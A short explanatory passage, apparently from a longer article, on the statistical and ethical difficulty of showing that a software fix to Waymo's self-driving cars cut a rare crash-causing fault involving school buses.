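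Installing the update on only half the fleet at first would give a fairer comparison, because both halves would encounter the same school buses in the same weeks. But the other half would still have a known defect. That is hard to justify unless those cars are kept away from school buses, in which case they can't be used for comparison.

Even a careful comparison takes a long time when failures are rare. If a fault used to cause one crash every 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a repeat to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, that would take about a year and a half, and the company would probably change the software again before then.
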